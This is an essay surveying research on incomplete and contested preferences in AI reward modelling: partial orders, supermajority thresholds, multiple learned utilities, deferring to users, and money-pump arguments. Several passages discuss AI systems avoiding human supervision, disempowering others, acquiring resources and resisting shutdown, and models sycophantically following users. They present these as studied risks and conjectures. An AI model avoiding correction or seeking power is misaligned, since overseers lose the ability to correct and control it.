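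The argument starts from impossibility theorems in ethics. These take several principles that each seem hard to deny and show that no complete ranking satisfies them all, because together they form a cycle. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, concerns populations. With invented numbers for people's welfare, it can run like this:

- P has 1,000 people at 90.
- Q has 1,000 people at 100 and a million people at 1.
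- R has 1,001,000 people at 2.
- S has 1,001,000 people at 3.

| Judgement | Principle behind it |
|---|---|
| Q is at least as good as P | Making everyone better off and adding lives worth living does not make things worse |
| R is at least as good as Q | Equality can make up for the loss of a few excellent lives if enough other people gain |
| S is better than R | With equal numbers and no inequality, higher welfare for everyone is better |
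| P is at least as good as S | Some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living |

The first three judgements imply that S is better than P, which contradicts the last one. Training on human feedback doesn't remove the problem. As Eckersley points out, a learned reward is also a complete ranking, and people who judge one pair at a time may well make all four judgements.

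A partial order can leave some of these pairs unranked, but not just one. If it leaves only P and S unranked, it still puts S above R, R at least level with Q, and Q at least level with P. By transitivity, it then puts S above P, which ranks the pair. The same reasoning applies to any other pair in the cycle, so the partial order must drop at least two of the judgements.

Leaving two pairs uncompared can force others to be left uncompared too. When S ranks above R and R ranks at least level with Q, if P is unranked against both Q and S, it must also be unranked against R. If R ranked at least level with P, S would rank above P, and if P ranked at least level with R, P would rank at least level with Q.

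Eckersley also offers an alternative that assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the chances of breaking each one add up to at least 100 per cent. At least one principle therefore has a 25 per cent chance or more of being broken. Likewise, in a cycle of n judgements, at least one has a 1/n chance or more of being broken.

### Giving up a principle instead

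Neither alternative satisfies all the principles. A principle that requires Q to be at least as good as P isn't met if P and Q are unranked. Eckersley calls this uncertain satisfaction, and it is a milder failure than ranking P above Q. So the designer can violate one principle and satisfy the other three, or leave some pairs unranked, which fails to meet two principles but contradicts none.

Many philosophers prefer to give up a principle. Some accept, for example, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build one such choice into a system, because people are too uncertain about which principle to reject and too divided politically.

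This is a good reason not to hide the choice inside an objective function, but it supports assigning probabilities to rankings more than it supports leaving pairs uncompared. If one of the principles is false and nobody knows which, a correct complete ranking may exist, and further argument could justify assigning it a higher probability. Leaving pairs permanently uncompared suits the different view that no such ranking exists.

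Probabilities don't guarantee that the system avoids a complete ranking either. If the designer gives each candidate ranking a utility function, weights each function by its ranking's probability and maximises the average, the result is a complete ranking that breaks at least one principle. The uncertainty makes a difference only if the system acts on it, for instance by asking a person when no option has a clear lead. Eckersley suggests such a rule, but accepts that any rule of this kind will sometimes violate a principle, if only by inaction.

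It is also unclear how many systems face such a cycle. A chatbot that answers questions about ibuprofen does not compare populations. Eckersley says that the same tensions already affect smaller decisions by bureaucracies and decision-support software, but he doesn't work through an example of a cycle in one. In the headache example, usefulness and safety conflict without forming a cycle, so the reason to leave X and Y unranked is the evaluators' disagreement rather than his theorems.

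He ends with two conjectures about powerful AI agents, neither of which he proves. Agents with certain, open-ended objectives would almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives would try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. A set of rankings gives no protection against an action that every ranking favours, and gaining resources could be such an action, since resources help with most goals.

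### Learning several utilities from one person's choices

A designer who represents a torn evaluator by a set of utilities has to learn them from her answers. Forced choices are poor evidence because they make her look inconsistent. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) instead lets a person keep more than one option. Shown several laptops, she rejects any she considers worse than another in the group and keeps the rest. She doesn't have to say which laptop she prefers to a rejected one.

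The model assumes that she has a fixed number of utilities. Apart from errors, she rejects a laptop when another beats it on all of them, and she keeps two laptops when each is better on at least one. With two utilities and only two options, the chance that she keeps both is:

P(keeps both) = 1 − Φ(d₁/s) × Φ(d₂/s) − Φ(−d₁/s) × Φ(−d₂/s)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the options on the two utilities, s is the typical size of her errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as before. If X is 1 point more useful than Y but 0.8 points less safe, and s is 0.5, she keeps both 92.5 per cent of the time. If X is instead 0.8 points safer, she keeps both only 7.5 per cent of the time. With one utility, each term in the formula has a single Φ and she never keeps both, so the model becomes an ordinary preference model.

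The model can also leave two options uncompared because they are equally good. If every utility rates them equally, the evaluator keeps both 50 per cent of the time with two utilities and 75 per cent with three. A model with too many utilities could therefore represent near-ties as conflicts between values. To choose the number of utilities, Benavoli and colleagues compare how well models with different numbers predict choices left out of the training data.

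Learning more utilities takes more data, though nobody has measured how much more for judgements of text. In their paper on AI safety, Benavoli and colleagues give two examples in which a single number describes each option. They learn one utility from 30 preferences in the first, and two utilities from 100 choices among 60 options in the second. They don't test whether fewer choices would be enough, and the simulated person makes no errors. Real responses also differ in many more ways than a single number can describe.

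The computation also grows with the number of options. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) note in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* that r options form r(r − 1)/2 pairs, so 60 options form 1,770. When people choose from groups of more than two, the computation can grow factorially with the size of the group, so showing a few responses at a time is more practical than showing dozens.

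The learned utilities have no labels, because swapping them doesn't change the predicted choices. Someone has to look at the responses that score highly on each utility to guess whether it represents safety. The designer also learns only how each utility orders the options from choices among single options, so they can't add the utilities together without further evidence, such as choices between lotteries.

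The model doesn't show why an evaluator kept both options. Benavoli and colleagues use several utilities both for someone with conflicting criteria and for someone who lacks knowledge, such as a buyer who doesn't know whether she will use a laptop for simulations or office work. The designer should rule out missing knowledge first, or the model may represent a missing fact as a lasting conflict of values.

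### How little stays ranked

The main objection to requiring unanimity is that it ranks very few pairs. Suppose each of 100 evaluators independently prefers A to B with 95 per cent probability. The chance that all of them prefer A is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent, so the pair would almost certainly stay unranked.

What the designer should do depends on why the remaining 5 per cent disagree. If everyone really prefers A and each person misclicks one time in twenty, the partial order mostly records mistakes. Asking each person three times and keeping the more frequent answer cuts the error rate from 5 to about 0.7 per cent if each person's errors are independent, and raises the chance of unanimity to 48 per cent. If 5 per cent of the population firmly prefers B, asking again won't change the result, and the missing ranking correctly shows that not everyone agrees.

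The number of ranked pairs also understates how useful the order is, because training a policy mostly requires identifying which responses to avoid. A response can be ruled out if every evaluator prefers the same alternative to it. Suppose five evaluators each rank 100 responses at random. On average, they all agree on only 1 pair in 16, but this rules out about 56 of the 100 responses. Real evaluators share some standards, so they should agree on more pairs.

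That advantage disappears as the set grows. With ten random rankings, more than 90 of the 100 responses remain on average. A designer with many evaluators can therefore keep one ranking per main camp instead of one per person. A shared judgement then requires agreement from every camp rather than every person, but whoever defines the camps decides which disagreements count.

### Supermajority thresholds

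The designer could also require less than unanimity and rank A above B when, say, 90 per cent of evaluators prefer A. In the example with 100 evaluators who each prefer A with a probability of 95 per cent, at least 90 of them prefer A 98.9 per cent of the time. But a threshold below unanimity can bring cycles back.

With m options, requiring more than (m − 1)/m of the evaluators to agree on each judgement rules out cycles. Suppose a cycle appeared, with A₁ above A₂, A₂ above A₃, and so on until Aₘ above A₁. Fewer than 1/m of the evaluators fail to support each of these m judgements, so even if these groups don't overlap, together they make up less than the whole population. At least one evaluator must then support every judgement in the cycle, which is impossible for anyone with a consistent ranking. A lower threshold is enough to rule out cycles among fewer options, so this one rules them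 out too. This is the arithmetic behind Eckersley's 1/n, with shares of evaluators in place of probabilities.

The rule must require more than two-thirds support. In the three-way cycle with three evaluators, exactly two-thirds support each judgement, so a rule that accepted exactly two-thirds would reproduce the cycle.

| Number of options | Agreement must exceed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% |
| 5 | 80% |
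| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

With 100 evaluators and 100 options, the threshold in the last row amounts to unanimity. On long lists, a threshold that guarantees no cycles therefore recovers few of the comparisons lost under unanimity. Actual data may contain no cycles at a much lower threshold, so a designer can choose a lower one and check the data for cycles.

The proof also assumes that the same evaluators judge every pair and that the share is a percentage of all of them, including those who call a tie or decline to answer. If the designer takes percentages only of those who answered, different people may decide each pair, and cycles can occur again.

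Ruling out cycles doesn't guarantee a partial order, because the result may still not be transitive. Suppose 40 per cent of evaluators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, 30 per cent rank them C, A, B, and 30 per cent rank them B, C, A. Then 70 per cent prefer A to B and 70 per cent prefer B to C. Both figures exceed two-thirds, so A ranks above B, and B above C. But only 40 per cent prefer A to C, so that pair stays unranked. The designer can restore transitivity by ranking A above C, but 60 per cent of evaluators prefer C. A higher threshold limits how many evaluators can disagree with the added judgement. If at least 95 per cent support each of the other two judgements, at least 90 per cent must prefer A to C.

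The headache example has three options, so the threshold must exceed two-thirds. Y beats X and Z with only 60 per cent support, so X above Z is the only judgement, as under unanimity.

A threshold doesn't distinguish mild objections from strong ones. Cailloux and Destercke describe a family of methods in which a strong objection can block a majority. In a simple version, A counts as better than B if it is at least as good on two of three criteria, unless B leads by two points or more on any criterion. Suppose three options score (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2). Each beats the next on two criteria, and the last beats the first, so majority rule produces a cycle. But each trails by two points on the remaining criterion, so the veto leaves all three unranked. If every score were half as large, no gap would reach two points and the cycle would return. The veto protects people with strong objections,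 but it doesn't always prevent cycles. If the form evaluators fill in separates slight from significant preferences, a designer could let a significant preference act as the veto.

### Evaluators who reserve judgement

Most of the rankings discussed so far come from people who can rank every response. A group may also include people like the sixth evaluator, who is torn, and the designer has to decide how her withholding judgement affects the group's judgement.

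Under the ordinary Pareto condition, the group must find A at least as good as B if every member does. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) applied this condition to members who each have a set of utilities. As Kurata and Nakamura explain the result, every utility in the group's set must be a weighted sum of utilities, one from each member. The weights can't be negative, but some can be zero, so the group can ignore a member and still meet the condition.

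The condition also allows the group to rank pairs that every member leaves uncompared. Suppose each member ranks one option at least as high as another only when it is at least as good on both usefulness and safety. A group that ranks everything by usefulness alone still satisfies the condition, because an option that is at least as good on both is at least as good on usefulness.

Kurata and Nakamura therefore study a second condition, which they call Pareto*. If no member finds B at least as good as A, then the group must not find B at least as good as A. Suppose a group consists of evaluators 1 and 2, who prefer X to Y, and the sixth evaluator, who can't compare them. The ordinary condition doesn't apply, because the sixth evaluator doesn't find X at least as good as Y. Under Pareto*, the group must either rank X above Y or leave the pair unranked.

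This condition provably restricts the group's set, as long as all the members' utilities agree on how to rank at least one pair of outcomes. For each way of picking one utility from each member, the set must contain some weighted sum of the utilities picked. The group therefore can't drop a utility that everyone shares. If all the members are torn between usefulness and safety, the two conditions together give the group the same incomplete preferences as its members.

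The unanimous partial order satisfies both conditions. It ranks B at least as high as A only when every member does, so it never does when no member does. A single reward can't always satisfy Pareto*. If every evaluator is unable to compare X and Y, none of them ranks either response at least as high as the other, so the group must leave the pair unranked too. Even giving both responses the same score breaks the condition, because equal scores rank each at least as high as the other.

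Respecting reserved judgement is harder when people hesitate because they are unsure of the facts. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) studies group members who each have one utility function but consider a range of probabilities plausible. In its example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo. The status quo is worth 0 to both, and the reform's effect depends on which of two events happens.

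| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | −70 |
| Bob | −70 | 30 |
| Average | −20 | −20 |

Ann and Bob both think the chance of event A is between 20 and 80 per cent. Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform if the chance is 80 per cent, and Bob expects to gain 10 if it is 20 per cent. So neither is willing to say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, and under Pareto* the group can't say so either. But a group that averages their utilities loses 20 from the reform whichever event happens, so it must prefer the status quo.

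Economists call this spurious unanimity. Ann and Bob agree only because each relies on a different probability, and at any single probability at least one of them expects to lose. Kurata and Nakamura prove that the problem is general if each member cares about some difference between outcomes that no one else cares about. Under Pareto*, a group with a single utility function can count the tastes of several members only if those members all assign the same single probability to each event. Otherwise the group's utility function reflects only one member's tastes, even if all members consider the same range of probabilities plausible.

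The theorem assumes that the group has a single utility function for outcomes, so it does not apply to a unanimous partial order that keeps Ann's and Bob's utilities separate. That order leaves the reform and the status quo unranked and satisfies Pareto*. But it can't be used to reject a reform that has a negative average under every belief.

Kurata and Nakamura also weaken Pareto* so that it covers only choices on which people's tastes agree. Suppose both politicians would gain 30 from the reform if event A happens and lose 70 if event B happens, so the reform is worthwhile only if A's chance is above 70 per cent. Ann puts that chance between 60 and 80 per cent, and Bob between 20 and 30. Neither is willing to say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo, and this time their agreement isn't spurious. The weaker condition stops the group from adopting 80 per cent as its only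 belief and endorsing the reform. In general, for each way of picking one plausible belief from each member, the group's own set of plausible beliefs must include some weighted average of those picked. This condition doesn't force the group to have a dictator, and the group can give weight to everyone's tastes.

A designer can apply this distinction only if the form records why an evaluator didn't compare a pair. "I can't judge this" concerns the evaluator's beliefs, while "each is better in a different way" concerns their tastes, so under Pareto* the second answer can affect the group's ranking. Skipping a pair expresses neither. If the designer treats skips as reserved judgements, evaluators who never read the two responses can stop the group from ranking those responses equal.

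## Choosing an action when the ranking is silent

The unanimous partial order for the headache responses rules out only Z, the padded version of X. The user still gets some reply, even if only a refusal, so the designer has to decide which responses remain acceptable and how the system chooses among them.

### Which responses stay in play

Suppose the set contains two utilities, usefulness and safety. X scores 10 on usefulness and 0 on safety, while Y scores 0 on usefulness and 10 on safety. A compromise, W (not the earlier variant of X), tells the user to follow the packet's instructions, briefly mentions a pharmacist, and scores 4 on both utilities.

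Benavoli and colleagues describe two rules for choosing in such cases. The first keeps every option that no other option beats, where one option beats another if it scores at least as high on every utility and higher on at least one. This rule keeps all three responses. The second keeps only options that are best on at least one utility, which removes W.

A broader version of the second rule also allows weighted averages of the utilities. With a weight of w on usefulness and 1 − w on safety, X scores 10w, Y scores 10(1 − w) and W always scores 4. The better of X and Y never scores below 5, so no weighting makes W best. If W scored 6 on both utilities, it would be best whenever w was between 0.4 and 0.6.

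| Response | Usefulness, safety | Nothing beats it | Best on one utility | Best under some weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Y | 0, 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| W | 4, 4 | Yes | No | No |
| W, if improved | 6, 6 | Yes | No | Yes |

A designer who has only rankings can't apply the weighted rule, because W comes second on both utilities whether it scores 4 or 6.

A policy that tosses a coin to choose between X and Y scores 5 on each utility on average, which beats the weaker W on both. So if the designer counts lotteries as options, even the first rule removes the weaker W, though not the improved version.

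The first rule can also keep far too many options. In Wang's example, neither preventing the Holocaust nor having a piece of cake beats the other on every objective, yet the choice is easy. Limiting the weights to a reasonable range fixes this. An option that scores 10 and 0 on two objectives doesn't beat one that scores 0 and 1 on both of them, but it wins under every weighting that gives usefulness 30 to 70 per cent of the weight.

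### Recognising a hard choice

Wang argues that current AI agents can't recognise a hard choice, meaning one between incomparable options, because they are built to optimise. An agent that uses one weighted score can only rate one option higher or rate both exactly equal. An agent that lists every unbeaten option includes two such options whether they are equal, incomparable or very different in value, so the list doesn't show which choices are hard. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over several actions doesn't show this either, since ignorance and equality also produce an even spread.

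Chatbots can write that a choice is hard, but Wang argues that they are predicting text, not weighing options, and so aren't really facing the choice. This matters less to a designer than to a philosopher, because a model that reliably predicted when people are torn could trigger a question to the user, whatever went on inside it. Wang accepts that such a model is possible in principle but doubts that ordinary evaluators can tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty, so the training labels would be poor. That worry is reasonable, though the paper has no data on it, and designers can use the small-improvement test to check.

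Wang's own proposal is an ensemble of reward models that weigh the same objectives slightly differently. If they all favour one option, the agent prefers it, and if they conflict, the choice is hard. Take three models that put 40, 50 and 60 per cent of the weight on usefulness:

| Model's weight on usefulness | X (10, 0) | Y (0, 10) | X improved to (11, 0) | X improved to (16, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
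| 40% | 4 | 6 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 60% | 6 | 4 | 6.6 | 9.6 |

The models rank X and Y differently, and still do after the small improvement to X, as they should if the options are incomparable. After the large improvement, they all rank X higher.

Wang doesn't test the idea. The ensemble would misclassify an ordinary tie between a slightly safer answer and a slightly more useful one as a hard choice, because models with different weights can all rate two options equally only if the options score the same on every objective. Somebody also has to set the range of weights, which determines how often the agent classifies a choice as hard. The models must differ only in their weights, because disagreement caused by too little data shows that the agent lacks information, not that the choice is hard.

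### Asking the user

Eckersley lists several things a system could do when its ranking doesn't settle the choice, such as doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random or searching harder for a clearly better option, and calls none of them ideal. A language model can easily search harder by writing another twenty responses, and may find one that beats both X and Y. If it doesn't, the simplest next step is to ask a question.

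Asking the user a question helps when the answer would change the ranking. Suppose X scores 10 points and Y scores 0 for half the people who send the headache prompt, and the scores are reversed for the other half. Answering without asking earns 5 points on average. Asking first earns 10, minus a penalty for the delay and effort, so it is worthwhile if the penalty is below 5. If X is better for 90 per cent of users, the system earns 9 on average by giving X without asking, so the penalty has to be below 1.

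The user may not know the answer, for example whether one of her other medicines matters. Asking her also won't resolve the disagreement if the objection doesn't depend on her circumstances. If evaluators 4 and 5 think no chatbot should ever name a dose, learning her age and prescriptions won't change their minds.

Eckersley suggests a threshold for when to ask a person. The system takes the option most likely to be best if it leads the next one by a set margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. If the designer treats the evaluators' votes as probabilities, Y leads X by 20 points. A margin of 10 points would then select Y, and a margin of 30 would lead to a question. (A share of votes isn't really a probability of being right, so the designer should treat these numbers as a rough guide.)

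The margin should depend on what is at stake. In *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016), a person has no settled preference exactly when her confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes of the decision. The same 60–40 split could then be enough to choose between two layouts but not between two pieces of medical advice. One of Hill's two strategies for a person who must choose anyway is to rely only on the beliefs she holds with enough confidence.

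### Handing the decision to someone else

The system can also pass the case to a reviewer or a professional. This suits rare, serious decisions that can be made slowly. Wang points out that a self-driving car would defeat its purpose and cause accidents if it handed every hard choice to its driver.

Even when a delay is acceptable, the number of cases is a problem. A service with a million conversations a day that sent 2 per cent of them to reviewers would create 20,000 cases. At five minutes each, that is about 208 eight-hour shifts every day, and tired reviewers may approve whatever the system suggests. Reviewers also have their own views. Evaluator 1 would send out X and evaluator 4 would send out Y, so whoever assigns the cases influences the outcome.

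People can avoid much of this work by choosing a rule once instead of deciding each case. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in the United States that simulated hundreds of ways to share organs between regions. The researchers removed any that were worse on every count and left the choice among the rest to the policy community. Once policymakers choose one, it ranks the patients automatically.

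### When a system has reason to defer

Benavoli and colleagues ask when a system built only to serve a person's preferences does best by letting her overrule it. The system can carry out a proposal, keep the status quo by doing nothing, or defer to her. If it defers, she either allows the proposal or switches the system off, which also keeps the status quo.

Suppose the supervisor has a single utility function, and the system gives equal odds to the proposal being 10 points better or 10 points worse than the status quo. Acting and doing nothing are then both worth 0 on average. Deferring to her is worth 5 if she always chooses correctly, because she allows the proposal only when it helps, and 3 if she chooses wrongly one time in five. But if the system is certain that the proposal is 10 points better, acting is worth 10, while deferring at the same error rate is worth only 8. A system that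 is certain therefore has a reason to avoid supervision by anyone who makes mistakes.

A system that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred in 1,000 simulations of the single-utility case, each with 30 noisy preferences to learn from.

Forced choices make this worse, because they can make a rational person with two utilities look unreliable. A system that is certain of her utilities and treats her varying choices as errors would never defer to her, even though she has made no error.

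Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the person say that options are incomparable, learning several utilities, and calling one action better than another only when it dominates the other, as in the rules of choice above. They prove that deferring to a rational person is then never dominated by acting or by doing nothing, because deferring has the same result as acting if she allows the proposal, and she refuses only proposals that aren't better than the status quo.

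However, "never dominated" is a weak guarantee. Suppose the status quo is Y, the proposal is X, and she doesn't find X better. Deferring then leads to Y, which scores 0 and 10, while acting leads to X, which scores 10 and 0. Neither action dominates the other, so the system may defer, but nothing favors deferring over acting. The designer has to add a rule that the system defers in such cases.

The guarantee also depends on how the system handles uncertainty. Suppose the proposal is equally likely to raise usefulness by 10 points and lower safety by 1, or to lower usefulness by 1 and raise safety by 10. The person knows which outcome will occur, finds the proposal incomparable with the status quo either way, and keeps the status quo. If the system averages each utility first, acting gains 4.5 points on both and dominates deferring. Benavoli and colleagues say that their results hold where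 one action is strictly better than the other, and this example does not meet that condition.

Their other assumptions are also demanding:

- There is one person with several utilities. The result doesn't say which of five evaluators should supervise the system.
- She applies her utilities without error. If she errs and the system is certain of her utilities, deferring is always dominated, even with incomparability allowed. If she errs and the system is uncertain, the answer depends on the case.
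- She keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better.
- Her messages are honest and cost nothing. In the version with one utility, any cost at all means that a system with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person.
- She and the system hold the same beliefs about the world.

The result is a good argument for recording incomparability and modelling uncertainty, but it doesn't show that a chatbot trained this way would accept correction.

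### Giving several answers

If nobody is available to decide, one response can sometimes serve both sides. It might give the dose and say plainly who should see a pharmacist first. If that response scored 8 on both usefulness and safety, it would be best for every weight on usefulness between 20 and 80 per cent.

Covering every view works when people want different things included, but not when one side wants something left out. Evaluators 4 and 5 would object to a dose in the third paragraph as much as in the first. It also takes space and can make a fringe opinion look as well supported as a common one.

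Several answers can also exist across a population without any user seeing more than one. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) list three common aims for a model that respects diverse values: covering the range of reasonable views, adapting to a chosen view, and matching the distribution of views in a population. They argue that a model can look diverse by these standards while only agreeing with each user. If the 40 per cent of users who write that they want a straight answer all get X, and the 60 per cent who sound worried about pills all get Y, the split in answers exactly matches the split among evaluators, but no user learns that there is another view.

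They propose that a model instead label a contested view as one of several, point out the conflict, and change its position for reasons rather than under pressure. In a small test on questions about contested values, with 198 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o, both models tended to follow the user's view and rarely revised their positions for good reasons. Newer models have since replaced both. Following the user's view is also less of a fault when the choice affects only the user, as with the tone of a letter.

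### Coin tosses, defaults and caution

Randomising is quick, takes little effort, and doesn't favour one side every time. It suits minor choices, such as Wang's holiday example, but not serious ones. The coin toss between X and Y scores an average of 5 on both utilities, but every user receives a response that scores 0 on one of them, and someone who asks twice may get contradictory advice.

Wang distinguishes picking an option from resolving the choice, which means forming a new preference by thinking about what matters. Sartre's student might do this and become a different person in the process. Wang argues that no known AI system can revise its own objectives like this, and that building one would be dangerous because its new objectives might conflict with ours and would be harder to trace. The argument for building one is that a system can be accountable only for choices it has resolved,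 but Wang admits that most philosophers doubt an AI system can be accountable at all. A chatbot that decided for itself how to weigh usefulness against safety would also be deciding for millions of people, because the answers they get would reflect its new priorities.

Keeping the status quo is the natural choice when a change is hard to undo, but it gives great power to whoever sets the starting point. X, Y and W are all unbeaten, so a system that moves only to a better option will stay with whichever of the three it starts from. Three developers could apply this rule to the same preferences and end up with three different options, and each could truthfully say that nothing better was available.

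A cautious statistic computed from the rewards gives a definite answer. The simplest is the lowest utility, which is 0 for X and Y and 4 for W, so the system picks W, a response that no weighting makes best. A milder rule subtracts k standard deviations from the mean. X and Y each have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so they score 5 − 5k, while W scores 4. The system therefore picks W whenever k is above 0.2.

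A cautious rule suits cases where a bad result for anyone is much worse than a mediocre result for everyone. Researchers have tried two such rules, the low-point ranking of jailbreak answers and MaxMin-RLHF. But the lowest utility is that of whoever objects most, so a cautious policy can come to favour vague answers that are unhelpful but offend nobody. The result also depends on the zero point of each utility, as with the worst-off rule.

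### What the policy learns from an unranked pair

Most of these choices happen while a system is running, but training may already have removed the need to make them. When people can't rank a pair of options, a designer training an ordinary reward model can simply treat their answer as containing no information, or as meaning that the options are about equally good. Eckersley finds both interpretations in existing systems.

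If the designer takes a missing ranking between two responses to mean no information, the pair is left out of the loss, as Christiano and colleagues did with incomparable clips in 2017. But the reward model still scores both responses using what it learned from other comparisons, so any preference between them is an unintended result of that data.

If the designer treats unranked responses as equal, training moves their rewards towards the same value. The experiments described earlier tried this with ties, but not with pairs that evaluators had called incomparable. As with ties under DPO, the policy then keeps the reference model's ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so this is another case of the status quo rule, with the reference model as the default.

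The designer can instead reward a response for covering several views. Vishwarupe and colleagues say this line of work has substantially broadened what models say, but note that evaluations are usually done on a whole set of outputs. A reward for coverage also requires a judge of which views are reasonable, and it could teach the policy to add a paragraph to every response saying that others disagree.

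The system has to store the separate utilities after training to keep the choice open until a user arrives. Wang notes that methods that train a model on written principles don't do this, because they settle the trade-offs when they build the reward. The designer could then train the policy to ask or defer when the utilities conflict, with a small penalty for each question to keep it from asking constantly. Neither Wang nor Benavoli and colleagues tested their proposals on a language model.

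### The money pump

Economists and philosophers have an older objection, that an agent acting on incomplete preferences can trade its way to a worse option. Suppose an agent prefers X+, an improved X, to X, and has no preference between Y and either of them. It owns X+. If someone offers Y in exchange, the agent may accept, since Y isn't worse. If someone then offers X for Y, it may accept again and end up with X, when it could have kept X+. If it paid a small fee for each trade, it would also lose money.

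The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses cases like this to argue that rational preferences must be complete. John Wentworth once defended the opposite view in his essay *Why Subagents?*, where he saw nothing wrong with an agent that refuses to trade an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one or the reverse. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) withdraw that claim and say that incomplete preferences do lead an agent to follow a worse plan than another it could have followed.

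An agent with circular preferences, who strictly prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, has a reason to make every losing trade. The agent with incomplete preferences is allowed to make the trades above but could decline either one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley therefore proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. After giving up X+ for Y, the agent keeps Y when offered X.

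*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns this reply into a theorem. The agent considers whole plans, finds the acceptable ones, and picks any that was not strictly worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point. At the start, the plan that ends with X is worse than the plan of keeping X+, so the agent rules it out. The agent may still keep X+, or trade for Y and stop. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, as long as its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The proof also covers uncertain outcomes if the agent plans by reasoning backwards from the end.

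Gustafsson answers that the options an agent has already lost shouldn't affect what it is rational to choose now. This is a serious point about rationality but a weak reason for a designer to avoid the rule, since a system can keep a record of what it turned down. The rule is also useful for developers. If evaluators can't rank a new policy against the current one, and then can't rank the next policy against that one, the third may be worse than the first by everyone's standards. Developers would catch this by comparing each candidate with all earlier policies, not just the last one.

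Refusing every trade-off can also mean missing improvements. Suppose one change to a chatbot would add 10 points of usefulness but remove 4 of safety, and another would add 10 points of safety but remove 4 of usefulness. A system that moves only to better options rejects both changes, even though together they would add 6 points to each measure. Only a system that plans for both changes at once can achieve this improvement.

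But planning across many decisions brings back something close to a complete ranking. If utilities add up across decisions and plans can include coin tosses, every plan that no other plan beats is best under some fixed weighting of the utilities. An agent that follows such a plan trades usefulness against safety at the same rate each time, as if it had a single utility. This worries people like Thornley, who wants to use gaps in an agent's preferences to keep it from resisting or seeking shutdown. If the agent acts as if those gaps were filled, this protection could fail.

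Petersen replies that the agent hasn't acquired a preference. A mule that can't compare hay with water may pick a direction at random, and anyone watching can then predict where it will end up, but both directions were acceptable when it chose. Petersen also proves two results for an agent that doesn't know which choices are coming. No gaps close if no new options appear, and if new options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the gaps can close. A reader objected in a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that the rule merely moves all of the closing to the first step.

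The objection has some force for a chatbot. Users who arrive after that first step get answers at the exchange rate it fixed, and it matters little to them that another rate would have been just as acceptable. Whoever picks the plan therefore sides with either evaluators 1 and 2 or evaluators 3, 4 and 5 for everyone who asks about a headache, even if the ranking doesn't place either group's view above the other's.

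## Testing whether disagreement has been represented

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs on which it gives the higher score to the response that most evaluators preferred. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the model represents disagreement. Suppose a population splits 60 to 40 on every pair. One model gives the majority's response a 99 per cent chance of being preferred, and another gives it 60 per cent. Both pick the same response on every pair, so they have the same accuracy.

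The majority label is also unreliable on such pairs. With five evaluators per pair, the minority's response gets more votes by chance 32 per cent of the time, so both models would score about 68 per cent.

Choosing a single winner also means treating other acceptable answers as mistakes. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, the response in position C came first on only 14 of 107 prompts, but a majority of evaluators accepted it on 73.

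### Predicted and observed shares

A better test compares the share of evaluators that the model predicts will prefer a response with the share who actually do. Both the evaluators and the prompts should be absent from the training data, because the model may otherwise reproduce chance disagreements in that data.

In this example, evaluators agree unanimously on half the test pairs and split 60 to 40 on the other half. The last column gives the average loss per judgement, calculated as in reward training.

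| Model | Prediction on unanimous pairs | Prediction on 60–40 pairs | Picks the majority's response | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain | 99% | 99% | 100% | 0.93 |
| Always 80 per cent | 80% | 80% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Recognises contested pairs | 99% | 60% | 100% | 0.34 |

A model that predicted 50 per cent every time would have a loss of 0.69, which is lower than the certain model's loss.

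The middle row shows why a calibration chart isn't enough. A model is calibrated if the choices it gives an 80 per cent chance happen 80 per cent of the time. The middle model is perfectly calibrated because the true shares, 100 and 60 per cent, average to 80, but its prediction is 20 points off on every pair. The loss detects this error because it is lowest when the prediction for each pair matches the true share.

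If the population of evaluators splits 60–40 on a pair, the share observed in a sample of five is typically off by 22 points, so even a perfect model will look wrong on individual pairs. With fifty evaluators, the typical error falls to 7 points. A designer can collect that many judgments per pair for a small test set and use the average loss for the remaining pairs.

A model can also match the overall distribution of ratings while making errors on individual pairs. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) compares how experts and models rated pairs of code samples. GPT-5's overall distribution of ratings was the closest to the experts', but its individual ratings were among the furthest from the experts' average. Some of that distance reflects disagreement among the experts rather than error by the model. If experts split evenly between ratings of 1 and 5,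 a model that faithfully gave one rating or the other would always be 2 points from the average. Comparing the predicted and observed shares of each rating on each pair would avoid this problem.

### Contested pairs and groups of evaluators

The next test is whether the model scores contested pairs as more divisive than uncontested ones. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models with similar accuracy, but some distinguished the two kinds of pair moderately well and others not at all. The test needs several evaluators per pair, because a few can happen to agree on a contested pair.

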